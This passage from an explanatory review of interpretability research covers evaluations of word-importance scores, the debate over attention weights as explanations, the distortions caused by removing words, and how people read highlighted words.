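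The two tests also rank the methods differently, partly because they measure different things. Suppose a text has 20 words, and a method gives a score of 3 to the word that matters and 1 to every other word. The method ranks the right word first, so its precision is perfect, but that word gets only 3/22 of the total score, or about 14%.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In both tests the researchers knew what to look for, whereas a developer checking a real model may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but only with images.

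They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the images of one class, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the class with the signal more than 85% of the time. A model counted as normal if this figure was below 10% for all three signals. They scored how similar each explanation was to one that highlighted only the signal, with 1 meaning that the two were identical.

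For hand X-rays with a tag, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag but still 0.46 to 0.61 when it did not, so the methods also produced false positives. For dogs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in the model that ignored it (0.76) than in the one that relied on it (0.71). All the methods had trouble with the blurred background.

In a separate experiment, 200 people saw a dog classifier's predictions and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using it. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with highlighted pixels, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. Only the group that had been warned and saw scores for named concepts instead of pixels rejected it, with a median of 2.

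*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It is uncertain how far either conclusion applies to text. A stray word resembles a hospital tag, because a reader can notice it once a method highlights it. A genre's style is more like the blurred background, because it is spread over the whole text and a reader could easily dismiss highlights on commas and common words as noise.

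### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are part of the model's own computation, whereas other word scores are calculated afterwards. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studies networks in which an LSTM turns each word into a vector and a single attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors. A word with a large weight is not necessarily the reason for the prediction.

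Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with scores from gradients and from deleting words, on tasks such as sentiment, medical diagnosis and question answering. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Task averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion. When they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This is probably because an LSTM's vector for a word also contains information about its context, so a weight on that vector applies to both the word and its context.

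They also changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one unfavourable film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but different weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts, and even shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. Predictions that a patient had diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in the medical notes are decisive.

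Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, so weights chosen by hand for a single text don't belong to any real model. They also pointed out that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. But they accepted the weak correlations.

In one test, they checked whether the weights contain useful information about words. They trained a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours, and fixed how much weight each word received. The table shows the network's F1 scores. The "alternative" weights come from a second LSTM that they trained to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words.

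| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every task except anaemia, the original attention was clearly more useful than the alternative, so the weights are not arbitrary. But a whole model can make nearly the same predictions with different attention, as the second LSTM did, although its attention differed less from the original than the alternatives Jain and Wallace found by changing one text at a time. On two news tasks, equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

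The exchange established that an attention map is not the only possible account of a prediction and that, in these networks, it often disagrees with other scores. Whether attention can count as an explanation remained unsettled. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that reflects what the model did. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) advises extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention, but notes that it can reveal when a model focuses on the wrong part of its input. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the debate unlikely to end soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu asked whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. Although they considered only tasks where attention agrees well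 with other importance scores, they concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation.

Neither side used test data where the important words were known in advance. Gradients and deletion can also be wrong, so when another score disagrees with them, we can't tell which one is wrong. The results also come from networks with one attention layer, while a transformer has many. But Hicke and Mimno's deletion tests on fiction suggest that similar caution is needed with transformers.

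### Why removing words can mislead

When the true answer is unknown, researchers often check a score by removing words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examined two common measures. Let P be the probability the model gives to its original answer:

sufficiency = P(full text) − P(only the important words)

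comprehensiveness = P(full text) − P(text without the important words)

Sufficiency measures how much the prediction weakens when only the important words are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much it weakens when they are removed. A good explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Both measures are averages over tests that keep or remove between 5% and 50% of the words.

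A model trained on complete texts has never had to classify texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the sentiment of single words. Hiding the only word leaves just a mask token, which never appeared in training. The model's output for that token depends on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights, yet every score is measured against that output. Hase and colleagues accept that removing words changes the prediction, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. LIME and Shapley values have the same problem because they also run the model on texts with missing words.

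The way words are removed affects how far a model's accuracy falls. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and took a smaller fall as a sign that the texts were less foreign to the model. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with a mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse for BERT on film reviews. Filling the gaps with likely words from another model, which sounds more natural, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

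Their main remedy is to add a shortened copy of every text to the training data, keeping the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This improved accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on complete texts by 0.7 points. It also changed the results of the checks. On SNLI's sentence pairs, a random search for good fragments gave an ordinary model a sufficiency of −1.5 points, meaning the model was more confident about the fragments than about the full texts. After the new training, sufficiency was 15.4 points, so the ordinary model's confidence in fragments had made the explanations look better than they were.

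Retraining produces a different model, so it can't explain one already in use. It also changes what the scores measure, because the retrained model learns to estimate the probability of the label given only the words it can see. Shown "unpredictable" without context, it should give an average of the probabilities for films and cars. Its scores would therefore depend more on how much information each word carries about the label, which is the second sense of importance.

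In these checks, random search also found more sufficient sets of words than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, using the same number of model runs. The only method that consistently beat random search was one that Hase and colleagues designed. It starts from ten random selections and keeps a change only if it improves the measure. Since it optimises the measure directly, its success doesn't show that it would find a planted shortcut.

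### How people read highlighted words

Readers can misinterpret even a correct score. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed people 150 sentences from Wikipedia in which darker shading marked more important words. They told participants that a model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The shading was random in one experiment, with 64 people, and showed SHAP scores from a real model in another, with 36 people.

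The shading of neighbouring words affected the ratings. With random shading, a dark "New" could make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important. When neighbouring words did not form a phrase, a dark word made the one next to it seem less important.

These effects were small compared with that of the word's own shading. Jacovi and colleagues report them as F statistics, which indicate how strongly the data support an effect but not how many points it adds to a rating. With random shading, F was 581 for the word's own shading, 16 for its length and between 0.5 and 1.5 for the statistically significant neighbour effects. With SHAP scores, F was 19 for the word's own shading and 1.1 for the only significant neighbour effect, which came from the word to the right within the same phrase. That effect was not significant with random shading. Both experiments therefore support the claim that neighbours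 matter, but the neighbours with significant effects differed between them.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep presenting importance word by word. Readers seem to treat "New York" partly as a unit even when the display scores its words separately. This might help them interpret "unpredictable plot", where the two words act together, but genre cues are usually scattered through a text. The study covered only adjacent words, so it doesn't show whether people would connect a highlighted word with a cue several sentences away.
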